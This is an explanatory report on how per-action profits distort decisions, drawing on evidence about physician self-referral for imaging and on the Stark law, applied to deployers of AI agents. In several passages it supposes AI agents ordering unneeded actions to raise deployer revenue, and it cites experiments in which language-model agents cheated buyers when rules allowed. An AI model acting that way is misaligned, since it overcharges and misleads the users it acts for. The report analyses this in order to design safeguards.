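# When an AI's deployer profits from each action it takes: evidence from medical imaging and safeguards for AI agents

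## What it means to profit from each action

An AI agent is a system that carries out steps itself, such as searching, placing an order, booking an appointment or changing a record. The deployer is the company or person that puts the agent to work and sets its instructions, tools and prices. Some deployers earn more when the agent does more, because they charge for each action, take a commission or bill for whatever the agent orders. Suppose a clinic owns a scanner and uses an agent to decide which patients with back pain get a scan. The clinic earns money on every scan the agent orders, including scans that patients do not need, even though nobody at the clinic has told the agent to order those.

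In a case like this, the agent decides on the clinic's behalf whether the scan happens, the clinic profits from it, and the patient bears its risks and pays for it, often together with an insurer. Problems arise when the same side decides and profits, because its income then depends on its own judgement of what somebody else needs. This does little harm if the person paying can check that judgement, as a customer can after buying another coffee. But a patient with back pain usually cannot tell, even afterwards, whether a scan was justified, because a clean result looks the same whether the suspicion that led to the scan was strong or weak.

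There is some evidence that the patient's ignorance matters. Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, cite a Swiss estimate that an average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. Doctors' families may also differ in health or in their willingness to have surgery. Separating the person who decides on treatment from the person who profits from it helps less than one might hope. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer (2020), in *Credence goods in the literature*, describe a laboratory experiment in which one participant diagnosed the patient and another supplied the treatment. Overtreatment (doing more than the case needs) fell by 26%, but undertreatment (doing less than it needs) rose by 19%, and the overall gain of 5% was too small to tell apart from chance.

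### How a margin moves the decision

A small model with invented numbers shows how the clinic's earnings change who gets a scan. A scan finds something useful with probability p, and a useful finding is worth 2,000 to the patient. The patient gives up 300 in money and risk combined. The average benefit is 2,000p, so the scan is worth doing when p exceeds 300/2,000, or 0.15.

A margin is what a deployer or doctor earns on an action after its cost. If the clinic's margin is 200 per scan and the decision counts it alongside the patient's gain, the scan goes ahead whenever 2,000p + 200 is more than 300, and the threshold for p drops to 0.05.

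The extra scans go to patients with probabilities between 0.05 and 0.15. A patient at 0.10 pays 300 for an expected benefit of 200 and so ends up 100 worse off on average, while the clinic earns 200. Patients above 0.15 would have had the scan anyway, and patients below 0.05 still go without. The extra scans are hard to identify individually because each had some chance of helping, and occasionally one does.

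A decision-maker may count only part of the clinic's margin. If w is the weight given to the margin, the threshold is (300 − 200w)/2,000, which is 0.15 at a weight of zero and 0.10 at a weight of one half. A larger margin also lowers the threshold, just as a larger weight does. At a margin of 300 and full weight, the threshold is zero and everyone with back pain gets a scan.

Volume-seeking behaviour means taking actions that raise the deployer's revenue but that a well-informed user would not want. The user is the person or organisation the agent acts for, in this case the patient. The definition is deliberately based on the user's interests, because the agent is supposed to act for the patient, and no patient would knowingly accept a loss of 100 so that the clinic could gain 200. An economist who cared equally about both would accept a threshold of 0.05, because part of the 300 that the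 patient gives up may be the same 200 that the clinic earns, and the economist would treat that part as a transfer.

Insurance complicates this. If an insurer covers 250 of the 300, the patient's own threshold falls to 50/2,000, or 0.025, and the patient and clinic will agree on nearly every scan. The insurer then bears most of the loss, though it is not present when they decide.

This reasoning is an old one in medicine. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates Pauker and Kassirer's rule for treatments, which is to treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating someone who does not. For the scan, B is 1,700 and H is 300, which again gives a threshold of 0.15. Adding the clinic's 200 to both outcomes raises B to 1,900 and lowers H to 100, which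 again gives a threshold of 0.05. Djulbegovic and colleagues note that clinicians have not widely used the rule and that the thresholds they apply in practice often differ from the calculated ones.

Those real thresholds can be estimated. *The Determinants of Productivity in Medical Testing* (Abaluck, Agha and colleagues, 2016) examined 1.9 million emergency visits between 2000 and 2009 by patients on Medicare, the US public insurance programme that mainly covers older people. It focused on CT scans for pulmonary embolism, a blockage in an artery of the lung, usually by a clot. A doctor whose scans mostly come back negative is probably scanning patients who are unlikely to have an embolism, and the study used this to estimate each doctor's threshold. Under its preferred assumptions, 84% of the doctors were overtesting, meaning that for the patients they only just chose to scan, the social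 costs of testing exceeded the social benefits.

None of those doctors earned a fee for ordering a scan. The payment went to the hospital and to the radiologist who read the scan, and the ordering doctor had at most a loose interest in the hospital's finances and in avoiding a lawsuit. So a low threshold for ordering scans does not prove a profit motive. It could also come from fear of missing a fatal clot, from training or from local habit. To attribute a low threshold to profit, a researcher needs to compare doctors who profit from scans with similar doctors who do not.

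Abaluck and colleagues also found that doctors gave too little weight to recognised risk factors in patients' medical histories. The simple model leaves out this problem because it assumes that whoever decides knows p. In the study's simulations, ending overtesting raised the net benefit of the scans by 60%, while weighting the risk factors better raised it by more than 300%, mainly because more patients with a clot were tested. An agent that scans many people may therefore be trying to increase the number of scans, or it may be bad at judging which patients need one, and the total number of scans will not show which.

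### Payment by the service, and sellers who know more than buyers

In medicine, payment for each action is called fee-for-service. MedPAC (2026), the commission that advises the US Congress on Medicare, says that paying separately for each service or item generally gives providers an incentive to increase the volume and intensity of care. Bundling several services into one payment weakens this incentive, and replacing the fees with a fixed sum per patient, called capitation, reverses it. In an experiment with medical students that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer review, patients tended to get too much care under fee-for-service and too little under capitation. The students also adjusted treatment to what would help the patient instead of simply maximising their income, which in the scan model puts w between zero and one.

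Per-action pricing, charging a customer for each action an agent takes, is the same arrangement applied to software. It is risky in both settings because the buyer is purchasing a credence good, a service whose seller knows better than the buyer how much of it the buyer needs, even after delivery. Car repair is the usual example. The owner notices undertreatment because the car still does not run. But if the car runs again after the mechanic replaces the engine, the owner cannot tell whether the replacement was necessary or was overtreatment, because a less expensive adjustment would have been enough.

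Dulleck and Kerschbamer turned this into a game that economists now use as the standard model. With the usual numbers, a buyer has either a big problem or a small one, with equal probability, and does not know which. The seller has two treatments. The expensive one costs the seller 6 and fixes either problem, while the cheap one costs 2 and fixes only the small problem. A solved problem is worth 10 to the buyer and an unsolved one is worth nothing. The seller posts a price for each treatment, and the buyer sees the prices and decides whether to visit. If the buyer does, the seller diagnoses the problem, treats it and sends the bill.

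Suppose the buyer can see which treatment the seller gave, so the seller has to charge the price for that treatment. The seller earns the high price minus 6 on the expensive treatment and the low price minus 2 on the cheap one. Neither margin depends on the buyer's actual problem, so a seller who cares only about money will give everyone the treatment with the larger margin.

| Price of cheap / expensive treatment | Seller's margin on each | What a self-interested seller does | Buyer's average gain |
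|---|---|---|---|
| 3 / 8 | 1 / 2 | Always gives the expensive treatment | 2 |
| 6 / 8 | 4 / 2 | Always gives the cheap treatment | −1 |
| 3 / 7 | 1 / 1 | Has no reason to prefer either | 5, if the seller then treats honestly |

With prices of 3 and 7, the seller earns 1 on either treatment and has nothing to gain from a false diagnosis. In theory, the market should reach these prices without intervention. Buyers who understand the game can infer a seller's incentives from its prices, so they avoid sellers with unequal margins, and competition then pushes the equal margins down. A seller with no competitors could keep higher margins, charging 6 and 10 to earn 4 on either treatment, and still have just as little reason to cheat.

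The result depends on strong conditions. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that buyers are alike, that a buyer who accepts a diagnosis also accepts the treatment, and that a seller with nothing to gain from cheating will be honest. The buyer must also be able to see which treatment the seller gave. Otherwise, a seller with prices of 3 and 7 can give the cheap treatment, bill for the expensive one and earn 5 instead of 1. Even raising the higher price from 7 to 8 would lead a purely self-interested seller to overtreat every buyer with a small problem.

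People playing the game for money rarely choose equal margins. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, ran it with 936 students under sixteen sets of rules. In the version where each buyer met one seller and could see the treatment, sellers chose equal-margin prices in only about 4% of cases. They most often chose prices of 6 and 8, which made the cheap treatment more profitable, and 60% of the buyers who needed the expensive treatment did not get it. The figure was 53% when buyers could not see the treatment, so visibility on its own did not help. A rule that required sellers to solve the buyer's problem did help, and trade rose from about half of all possible deals to 82%. Even when sellers offered equal-margin prices, they gave the expensive treatment to 40% of the buyers who had a small problem. A payment scheme with equal margins removes a reason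 to cheat, but somebody probably has to impose it, and it does not guarantee the right treatment.

The clinic's agent also chooses between ordering a scan and advising the patient to keep moving and come back in six weeks. If the clinic charges only for scans, it earns 200 on each scan and nothing on the advice. It could equalize these margins by charging the same fee for every assessment and supplying scans at cost. Any deployer that bills by the action has this problem, because it earns nothing when its agent takes no further action.

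### A deployer that wants more, and an agent that favours more

A doctor who owns a scanner can both order scans and profit from them. When a clinic deploys an AI agent, the agent orders the scans and the clinic receives the money. Extra scans can then have different causes. The clinic may want them and encourage them by writing an instruction, making a scan the easiest order to place, or choosing whichever model orders the most. Or the agent may itself tend to order scans, for instance because its training rewarded it more often for doing something than for advising rest. Such an agent would keep ordering extra scans even at a clinic that earned nothing from them, much as the emergency doctors did.

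The difference matters for the remedy because changing how the clinic is paid removes its reason to arrange extra scans but leaves the agent's own habit unchanged. The two can also combine without anyone intending it, because a clinic that earns 200 on each scan has little reason to look for a fault in its agent that raises revenue. The definition of volume-seeking behaviour covers all of these cases, since it depends on what the action does for the deployer and the user and doesn't require bad intent.

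Experiments can separate the two by changing what the deployer asks for. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) had people play the credence-goods game as sellers and let some choose the objective of a language model that would set prices and pick treatments for them. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) compared models told to pursue their own profit with models given no objective. In one-off games, both kinds tried to cheat buyers when the rules allowed it.

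Users of AI agents are most like patients in being unable to judge whether a service is needed. Someone who pays an agent to research a purchase can't tell whether the fortieth search was necessary, just as a patient can't tell whether a scan was. The comparison is weaker on visibility, because a patient at least knows that a scan took place, whereas an agent may take hundreds of cheap steps that its user never sees. Software can log every step, which should make it easier to show the buyer what the seller did than it is in a garage, but even a complete log doesn't show whether each step was necessary.

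This report uses medical imaging as its comparison because doctors with a financial stake in a scan and doctors without one both had to decide whether to send a patient for it. Insurers' claims data recorded what both groups ordered, so researchers could measure the effect of self-referral, which is when a doctor sends a patient for a service that earns money for the doctor or a family member.

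## The first studies of doctors who owned scanners, 1970 to 1992

For most of the twentieth century, the American medical profession trusted its ethics to keep a doctor's ownership of an X-ray machine from affecting what the doctor ordered. The Institute of Medicine's *Physicians and Entrepreneurism in Health Care* (1986) describes the ideal as a duty to put the patient's interests ahead of the doctor's own. The American Medical Association once went further, telling doctors to earn professional income only from services they performed themselves. The Institute suggests that the Association may have later dropped that rule because so many doctors were already earning money from their own laboratories and X-ray machines. Rodwin's *The Organized American Medical Profession's Response to Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1992) traces a similar retreat on other conflicts. Early in the century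 the profession adopted codes against practices such as paying commissions for referrals, but it could not enforce them and came to rely on disclosure to patients and the goodwill of individual doctors.

Luft (1983), in *Economic Incentives and Clinical Decisions*, reported that most doctors denied that money influenced their decisions about patients, while economists thought it had a major influence. Luft also explained how both groups could be describing the same behaviour. Suppose clinical facts account for 95% of a decision and money for 5%. A doctor thinking about one patient will hardly notice the money. But clinical facts differ from patient to patient and tend to cancel out over thousands of cases, while money always influences decisions in the same direction. The records of many patients can therefore show a pattern even when no single order looks wrong. The same should be true of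 an AI agent, so someone who reads the log of one task is unlikely to notice a 5% influence.

### X-rays for older patients

One of the earliest comparisons was Childs and Hunter's *Non-Medical Factors Influencing Use of Diagnostic X-Ray by Physicians* (1972). It used records from a medical assistance programme for older people, so the patients had similar incomes and the same insurance. Some of their doctors took X-rays themselves, while others sent patients to radiologists, the specialists in imaging. According to Luft's account of the study, patients whose doctors had their own machines were twice as likely to get an X-ray. These doctors also chose simpler examinations, often a single view of the chest or fluoroscopy (a live X-ray image) on its own. Radiologists generally avoided both because they provided little useful information.

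Childs and Hunter thought that an owner would want to recover the machine's cost and earn income from it. They also cautioned that a machine in the office is easier to use than one elsewhere. Training also affected use, since younger doctors used X-rays more than older ones, and specialists more than general practitioners.

Luft raised the objection that doctors who value X-rays highly for clinical reasons may be the ones who buy the machines, in which case heavy use leads to ownership rather than the reverse. This objection applies to nearly every study of this kind. Luft replied that the owners' reliance on uninformative examinations suggested a lack of clinical sophistication. That reply is fairly weak, because a doctor can sincerely believe in X-rays and still be bad at choosing them. A better answer would compare the same doctor's use of X-rays with and without a financial stake.

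### The same doctors under two pay schemes

Comparing doctors by how they are paid runs into a similar problem, because doctors choose where to work, and one who likes to operate may avoid a prepaid group. Epstein, Begg and McNeil (1986) compared similar patients with high blood pressure in large medical groups, some paid a fee for each service and others a fixed sum in advance. The fee-for-service doctors ordered 50% more electrocardiograms and 40% more chest X-rays, although the X-ray difference could have been chance. Hlatky and colleagues (1981, described by Luft) removed differences between patients by sending identical case histories to heart specialists. Those in independent fee-for-service practice were more likely to recommend tests and surgery than those in a prepaid group. Nearly all the specialists recommended surgery for the most severe disease, and they disagreed mainly about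 milder cases, where research gave no clear answer. That fits the scan model, in which a margin changes decisions only about patients whose need is doubtful.

Hemenway, Killen and colleagues (1990), in *Physicians' Responses to Financial Incentives*, avoided this problem by following doctors who stayed in the same jobs while their pay changed. Health Stop, a chain of walk-in clinics in the Boston area, had paid its doctors a flat hourly wage. In the mid-1980s it began offering bonuses based on the gross revenue each doctor brought in. The study covered 15 doctors, each working full time at a different clinic, and compared the same winter months before and after the change. Laboratory tests per visit rose by 23% and X-rays per visit by 16%. The doctors also saw 12% more patients a month, and total charges rose by 20% after inflation.

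This is strong evidence because most differences between doctors stay the same from one winter to the next. A doctor who trained at a cautious hospital or dislikes uncertainty does so under both pay schemes, so these traits cannot explain a change from one scheme to the other. The objection about heavy users buying machines does not apply either, since the company owned the equipment throughout. However, the study covered only 15 doctors and had no comparison group of similar doctors whose pay stayed the same. A worse season for chest infections or new pressure from managers could have produced some of the increase.

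Health Stop is probably the closest of these early cases to a company that deploys an AI agent. The company earned money on X-rays both before and after the bonus, but its doctors ordered more once they received some of that money. In the scan model, the bonus raised w, the weight given to the margin. An AI agent does not receive a salary, so a deployer would have to raise w through the agent's instructions or training. Researchers can give one agent the same case under two payment schemes, a cleaner test than comparing two winters. The objection about heavy users would still apply, though, if the deployer had picked that agent because it takes many actions.

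### Comparing patients with the same complaint

A study of 15 doctors cannot show how much imaging varies with ownership across ordinary practice. *Frequency and Costs of Diagnostic Imaging in Office Practice* (Hillman, Joseph and colleagues, 1990) used a large private insurer's database to examine 65,517 episodes of outpatient care by 6,419 doctors. The patients had seen a doctor for a new cough or cold, pregnancy, low back pain or, in men, difficulty urinating.

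An insurance claim is a bill for a service. An episode groups the claims from one patient's bout of a problem, from the first visit through any scan and follow-up. Episodes let researchers compare doctors treating the same problem. Without that grouping, a doctor who treats mostly bad backs would order more spine X-rays than one who treats mostly colds, whatever either of them earns. Episodes also include patients who never had an X-ray, whom a study of imaging bills alone would miss.

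For all four complaints, doctors who used imaging equipment in their own offices obtained imaging 4.0 to 4.5 times as often as doctors who always referred patients to radiologists. For chest X-rays, spine X-rays and ultrasound in pregnancy, they also charged more than radiologists did for examinations of similar complexity. Together these differences made their average imaging charge per episode 4.4 to 7.5 times as high. The top ratio of 7.5 implies that, for at least one complaint, they charged at least two-thirds more per examination, since they obtained imaging at most 4.5 times as often. Results were similar in a separate analysis that controlled for the doctor's specialty.

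Hillman, Olson and colleagues (1992), in *Physicians' utilization and charges for outpatient diagnostic imaging in a Medicare population*, then applied the method to 174,800 claims from the health and retirement funds of the United Mine Workers of America, covering ten complaints in a mostly older population. Self-referring doctors used imaging 1.7 to 7.7 times as often as doctors who did not self-refer, a range that Axis Imaging News' *Driving Up Costs* also cites. The difference depends on the complaint, so a single multiplier for the effect of ownership would be misleading.

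Comparing episodes controls for patients' complaints but not for their severity. Patients in severe pain might seek out offices with an X-ray machine. The two studies could not rule this out, although severity would have to differ a great deal to produce a fourfold gap among patients with the same complaint. Later research made this explanation less likely. Gazelle, who led one such study, said in the Harvard Gazette's *Economic motivation could underlie some ordering of imaging tests* (2007) that adjusting for patients' age and other illnesses strengthened the link between self-referral and imaging.

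The gap could also exist because doctors who referred patients to radiologists ordered too little imaging, perhaps because sending a patient across town is a nuisance. Some of them may have missed disease as a result. Hillman and colleagues acknowledged in 1990 that they could not tell from their results which group used imaging more appropriately.

The finding also called for caution because radiologists stood to gain from it, since they get more work when other doctors stop doing their own scans. Hillman was a radiologist, and his co-author Jonathan Sunshine worked for the American College of Radiology, the specialty's professional body. Their stake in the answer does not make the insurers' records wrong, but it could have influenced which medical complaints they studied and how they classified doctors. The finding would be more convincing if researchers outside radiology reached a similar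 result.

### Doctors who invested in outside centres

Some doctors bought shares in separate scanning centres and sent patients there, an arrangement known as a joint venture. Diagnostic Imaging's *Florida study uncovers joint venture problems* reported that supporters of these ventures dismissed the 1990 study because it covered only equipment in doctors' own offices. The next evidence came from Florida, where a state board asked researchers at Florida State University to find out who owned the state's medical facilities. Their survey included 220 freestanding imaging centres, of which 177 replied. Using the full survey, Mitchell and Scott (1992) estimated in *New Evidence of the Prevalence and Scope of Physician Joint Ventures* that at least 40% of Florida doctors who treated patients had invested in a business to which they could refer them.

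The state's draft report said that people in Florida paid more for imaging and were referred for it more often than people elsewhere. It attributed this to the near-monopoly of doctor-owned ventures over outpatient MRI and CT scans. The comparison between states is weak evidence, because Florida has an unusually old population and differs from other states in many other ways. Researchers could hardly compare doctor-owned MRI centres with independent ones inside Florida, because doctors had invested in all but one of the state's 39 freestanding MRI centres, according to GAO's *Physicians Who Invest in Imaging Centers Refer More Patients* (1993). GAO, then called the General Accounting Office, audits federal programmes for Congress.

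*Referrals to Physician-Owned Imaging Facilities Warrant HCFA's Scrutiny* (GAO, 1994) instead compared doctors who had invested with doctors who had not. GAO matched the Florida ownership records with Medicare claims from 1990, which gave it 2,395 investors and 13,762 other doctors. It then compared how many scans the two groups ordered per 1,000 office visits within each specialty.

The adjustment for specialty and visits greatly narrowed the gap between investors and other doctors. Diagnostic Imaging reported that investors were 14% of the doctors who referred Medicare patients for imaging but made 34% of the MRI referrals. That is about three times as many per doctor as non-investors made. After the adjustment, investors ordered 54% more MRI scans than other doctors. Much of the raw gap probably arose because doctors who needed MRI in their work were also keen to invest in it. For instance,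 about 24% of Florida's neurosurgeons had a stake in an MRI centre.

GAO also compared doctors who provided most of a given type of imaging in their own practices with doctors who sent most of it out.

| Type of imaging | Investors in outside centres, relative to non-investors | Doctors imaging within their practice, relative to those who sent patients out |
|---|---|---|
| MRI | 1.54 | about 3 |
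| CT | 1.27 | about 2 |
| Ultrasound of the heart | 1.27 | 4.8 |
| Other ultrasound | 1.22 | 5.1 |
| Complex X-rays | 1.22 | about 2 |
| Simple X-rays | about 1 | about 2 |

Convenience is not a good explanation for the investors' extra orders, because their patients, like other doctors' patients, had to go to a separate building for the scan. Investors also did not order more simple X-rays, as they probably would have if they had sicker patients or were simply enthusiastic about imaging. The gap was largest for MRI, one of the most expensive types of scan. Doctors with a stake in a centre that offered MRI ordered twice as many MRI scans as non-investors.

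The objection about heavy users still has some force, because companies sometimes chose their investors. *Physicians and Entrepreneurism in Health Care* notes that some companies building imaging centres took local doctors as minority partners and deliberately included some who were likely to refer patients. Such a company has a strong incentive to approach doctors who already order many scans.

The larger ratios for imaging within a practice are harder to interpret because they could have several causes. A practice that owns its equipment keeps the whole margin on a scan, whereas an investor gets only a share of a centre's profits. The machine is also nearby, and the practice may have bought it because its doctors expected to use it often. GAO could not separate these causes, and researchers only later tested the last by following doctors before and after they acquired a scanner. A deployer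 whose agent uses the deployer's own paid tools is more like such a practice than like an outside investor, because it keeps the full margin and its agent can reach the tool in one step.

GAO also had trouble identifying which doctor had ordered each scan. Only 41% of the imaging claims named the referring doctor, so for many of the others GAO looked for a doctor the patient had seen between three weeks before the scan and one week after it. After checking about 100 services at each of five centres, GAO estimated that this method had identified the right doctor 89% of the time. Some centres refused to name their investors, so GAO had to count those investors as non-investors, which probably made the gap look smaller than it was. Logs of AI agents should largely avoid the first problem if they record which agent placed each order. The second could easily recur, because an outsider may not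 know that a deployer earns a commission.

An earlier study of Maryland and Pennsylvania, GAO (1989), had less consistent results. Doctors who owned laboratories or imaging centres tended to order more laboratory tests than other doctors, but they placed fewer orders for some services. Still, the complaint about who carried out the research is largely answered by the Florida results, which came from a university and a government auditor, neither of which had an interest in winning work for radiologists.

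### Whether patients needed the extra scans

Counting scans cannot show whether patients needed them, and GAO did not try to judge need for the almost 2.5 million imaging services in its data. Swedlow, Johnson and colleagues (1992) assessed need in *Increased Costs and Rates of Use in the California Workers' Compensation System*. Workers' compensation insurance pays for treating injuries at work. Reviewers judged 38% of the MRI scans requested by self-referring doctors medically inappropriate, compared with 28% of those requested by doctors with no financial stake.

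The consulting firm Mercer carried out the study for an insurer, Industrial Indemnity, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Workers' comp data fuels state referral ban bill*. The insurer had a financial interest too, since it saves money when reviewers call a scan unnecessary. But a strict standard would raise both percentages, and it would explain the ten-point gap between them only if the reviewers were harder on doctors they knew had a stake.

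This makes it difficult to argue that self-referring doctors ordered more only because other doctors were ordering too little. If that were so, no larger a share of their scans should have failed the review. But 28% of the scans failed even when the doctor earned nothing from them, so removing the profit would have left a good deal of overtreatment in place, as it did among the emergency doctors whom Abaluck and colleagues studied.

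The percentages also show why a review of individual scans may miss much of the effect. Suppose doctors with no financial stake order 100 MRI scans, of which 28 are inappropriate. If a stake raises the total by 54%, as in Florida, and the inappropriate share to 38%, as in California, there are 154 scans, about 59 of them inappropriate. Of the 54 extra scans, 31 would fail the review and 23 would pass. The two figures come from different patients and different states, so this is only an illustration. But it suggests that reviewers could approve a large part of the increase, either because some of those patients benefited or because the reviewers' standard let doubtful scans through.

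## The ban on self-referral and its exception for in-office scans

Congress first banned self-referral in 1989, before most of the evidence on scanners existed, but only for clinical laboratories. That ban took effect in 1992. In 1993, after the Florida research, Congress extended it to imaging, physical therapy, hospital care and several other services, starting in 1995. The ban is usually called the Stark law, after Pete Stark, the California congressman who sponsored it.

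### How the ban works

The current statute, published in the Social Security Administration's *Limitation on Certain Physician Referrals*, applies when a doctor or a doctor's close relative has a financial relationship with a business. The doctor may not refer Medicare patients to that business for any service the statute lists, and the business may not bill anyone for a service provided through such a referral. A financial relationship can be an ownership stake, including a loan to the business or shares held through another company. It can also be a compensation arrangement, which means almost any payment between the doctor and the business, in cash or in kind.

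The ban exempts some ownership stakes, such as shares in a listed company with more than $75 million in equity. It also does not count a radiologist's request for a scan as a referral if another doctor asked for the consultation. This is reasonable, since radiologists mostly see patients sent by other doctors, but it leaves radiology, which competes with self-referring doctors, largely outside the ban.

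When a referral breaks the law, Medicare does not pay for the service, and a business that has already collected the money must refund it. The government does not have to prove that anyone meant to profit or that the patient did not need the scan. Fines do depend on knowledge. Before adjustments for inflation, the statute allows up to $15,000 for each service that someone bills when they know, or should know, that Medicare may not pay for it. It allows up to $100,000 for a scheme to get around the ban, such as two doctors agreeing to send patients to each other's scanners.

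The older Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to pay or accept anything of value in return for referring patients whose care a federal health programme covers. It applies to anyone, not only doctors. A prosecutor has to prove that the person acted knowingly and willfully, and a conviction can bring up to ten years in prison.

If a neurosurgeon owns a tenth of an MRI centre and receives a tenth of its profits, a prosecutor would struggle to prove that this money was a reward for referrals, because an investor with the same stake who referred nobody would receive the same amount. Without requiring that proof, the Stark law bars Medicare from paying for scans of patients the neurosurgeon sends there. The ban also applies to a neurosurgeon who orders only necessary scans, so the law needs a long list of exceptions for arrangements that Congress considered harmless or useful.

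A rule that ignores motive would suit AI agents because an agent that orders too many scans may have no motive to prove, and its deployer may never have told it to order them. But enforcement would be harder. Medicare can refuse a bill because it is the payer, whereas many users of AI agents pay separately, and no single payer can demand a deployer's financial records on their behalf.

### Why practices could keep their scanners

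The most important exception for imaging covers services that doctors provide within their own practices. MedPAC's *Improving payment accuracy and appropriate use of ancillary services* (2011) lists its conditions. The referring doctor, a colleague in the same group or someone they supervise must carry out the scan. The scan must take place in a building where the referring doctor also does other work, or in a central facility the group uses for such services. The doctor, the group or a company they wholly own must bill for the scan.

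These conditions govern who performs the scan, where it happens, and who collects the payment. They do not require a same-day scan or a necessity check, which is a review of whether the case called for the scan. Yet speed was a large part of the reason for the exception. Winter (2010) told MedPAC's commissioners in a presentation, *Addressing the growth of ancillary services in physicians' offices*, that a key rationale was to let doctors provide such services during an office visit. Imaging Technology News reports MedPAC's view that the exception was for "quick turnaround" services such as laboratory tests and X-rays. The exception also applied to CT and MRI scans.

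Congress could have left MRI out of the exception, as it did most durable medical equipment, such as wheelchairs. It had evidence about imaging inside practices from the 1990 study by Hillman and colleagues. GAO's later Florida figures make the choice look odder still. The gap in MRI orders was wider for doctors who scanned within their practices, which Congress had permitted, than for those with the investments in outside centres that it had banned. Profit may not explain all of that difference.

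A doctor who wanted income from scans now had good reason to bring the scanner into the practice. According to a survey that MedPAC cites, by 2008 17% of doctors worked in practices that owned or leased MRI or CT machines, and 23% in practices with X-ray equipment. Imaging made up 38% of Medicare's payments to cardiologists for doctors' services that year.

A practice without its own scanner could lease a block of time on another provider's, send its patients there and bill Medicare itself. If Medicare paid $550 for a scan and the provider charged the practice $350, the practice would keep $200. MedPAC cites data from a California health plan in which more than 60% of the doctors who billed for MRI or CT scans used a block lease or a similar arrangement. Such leases could satisfy the exception if, for instance, the scanner was in the same building as the doctor's office. Medicare later barred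 independent testing centres at fixed sites from leasing out their scanners in this way, but group practices could still lease time to one another.

According to Winter's figures, the number of imaging services per Medicare patient rose by 4.3% a year between 2003 and 2008 in doctors' offices and other places paid under the same fee schedule, and by 0.4% a year in hospital outpatient departments and other settings. Over five years, that compounds to about 23% and 2%. The faster-growing category includes radiologists' own offices, so self-referral cannot account for all of the difference, although GAO later found that self-referred MRI scans grew much faster than other MRI scans between 2004 and 2010. MedPAC also lists new clinical uses, fear of lawsuits, patient demand and badly set prices among the causes of growth. The exception probably affected who owned the new scanners more than it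 created demand for them, but owning a scanner gave a practice's doctors a reason to use it.

The law does limit how a group divides the money. A group may not pay a doctor according to the number of scans the doctor refers, but it may pay everyone a share of its overall profits. In a group of ten with equal shares, a margin of 200 on a scan is worth only 20 to the doctor who orders it. In the earlier scan model, that would lower the threshold from 0.15 to 0.14, compared with 0.05 for a doctor who practises alone and keeps the whole 200. But the group still earns 200 and can encourage scanning in other ways, for example by making its own scanner the easiest one to book. A deployer can likewise shape what its agent orders without paying the agent anything.

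If regulators banned commissions from outside sellers but exempted a deployer's own tools, deployers would have a similar reason to build or rent their own. The user might then face the same incentive from a different company.

### Whether in-office scans are faster

Defenders of the exception have a serious argument, which GAO's *Medicare* (2012) summarises as rapid diagnosis, better coordination and convenient access. An orthopaedist who can X-ray a swollen wrist in the office can find and treat a fracture the same morning. The patient makes one trip, and the doctor who examined the wrist also sees the image. A patient who cannot easily travel might never get to a radiologist across town. MedPAC was worried about self-referral but accepted that many in-office services let doctors diagnose and treat illness more quickly and precisely.

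The argument is stronger for X-rays than for expensive scans. According to GAO, MedPAC found in June 2010 that fewer than a quarter of MRI and CT scans, and 8.4% of brain MRI scans, took place on the same day as an office visit. Diagnostic Imaging reports that Jonathan Sunshine and Mythreyi Bhargavan of the American College of Radiology found that only 15% of Medicare patients received same-day service for high-technology imaging such as CT, MRI and nuclear medicine. The College has a stake in the answer, but MedPAC has none and its findings are similar.

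Even these low figures may overstate how often patients get a scan at the same visit where the doctor orders it. A patient might have an MRI on the morning of a follow-up visit, weeks after the doctor ordered it, and a claims record would show the scan and a visit on the same day. MedPAC also noted that when orthopaedists and neurologists acquired MRI machines, much of the increase in their scanning did not take place on the day of the patient's first visit, so convenience during that visit cannot explain that part of the increase.

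Same-day figures can miss some of the time that in-office scanning saves, because a scan two days later in a familiar building may still come sooner than one elsewhere after a three-week wait. Yee (2010), in *MedPAC*, quotes another objection from Tim Trysla, a lobbyist for wider access to imaging, who accepted the basic finding but asked what it showed about the quality of care. His question is fair, and a better test would measure how the patients fared.

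Sunshine, Bhargavan and Danny Hughes came closer to this by comparing episodes of illness. Diagnostic Imaging reports that self-referral was associated with significantly higher costs for most of the combinations of condition and imaging they studied. It was not associated with shorter illnesses, except when doctors self-referred patients for X-rays for a few common conditions. The length of an illness is a rough measure of benefit, since a scan can reassure a patient or rule out cancer without shortening the illness. Still, faster diagnosis ought to shorten at least some illnesses, and the study found this benefit only for X-rays, one of the services for which MedPAC thought the exception was intended.

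Convenience alone can also lead to overtreatment. In *Physician Self-Referral* (2013), written testimony to Oregon legislators, the radiologist Christopher Altenhofen argued that easy access increases the number of scans with negative results even when the doctor has no financial stake. Altenhofen also said that some practices had several offices but only one scanner, so patients drove past one or two radiology centres to reach it. Radiologists stood to gain from a ban, and Altenhofen did not say how common such journeys were.

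Based on the same-day evidence, Winter presented an option in which Medicare could remove a test from the exception if doctors provided it on the day of a visit less than, for example, 50% of the time. Ordinary X-rays would probably have stayed in the exception, while most MRI would have been removed. Another option was to keep the exception only for practices that coordinated care closely, such as groups whose doctors provided at least 90% of their services through the group. But Winter pointed out that even well-coordinated groups earn more by providing more services when Medicare pays for each one.

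MedPAC decided in 2011 not to recommend narrowing the in-office exception. It feared that doing so would discourage practices from combining different kinds of care, and it doubted that anyone could write a rule separating groups that improved care from groups that merely sold more scans. It preferred to change how Medicare paid. Congress and regulators have since made small changes to the law, adding a duty to tell patients about other places to get a scan and, in 2020, new exceptions for value-based payment. The in-office exception still covers MRI and CT.

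The convenience argument is weaker for AI agents because an agent can usually call an outside service about as quickly as its deployer's own, whereas a patient may save an hour's journey by using the scanner down the corridor. A deployer could still have good reasons to prefer its own tools, such as security or compatibility, and could offer evidence for them. A same-day test would be useless because nearly every action would pass it.

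### Rent for every scan

A doctor could also profit from a scanner in someone else's building. Under a per-click lease, the doctor rents a machine to a hospital and refers patients there. The hospital bills Medicare and pays the doctor a fee each time it uses the machine. The Stark law allows doctors to rent out equipment if the lease meets certain conditions, including a term of at least a year and a market rent that is set in advance and doesn't depend on the volume or value of referrals.

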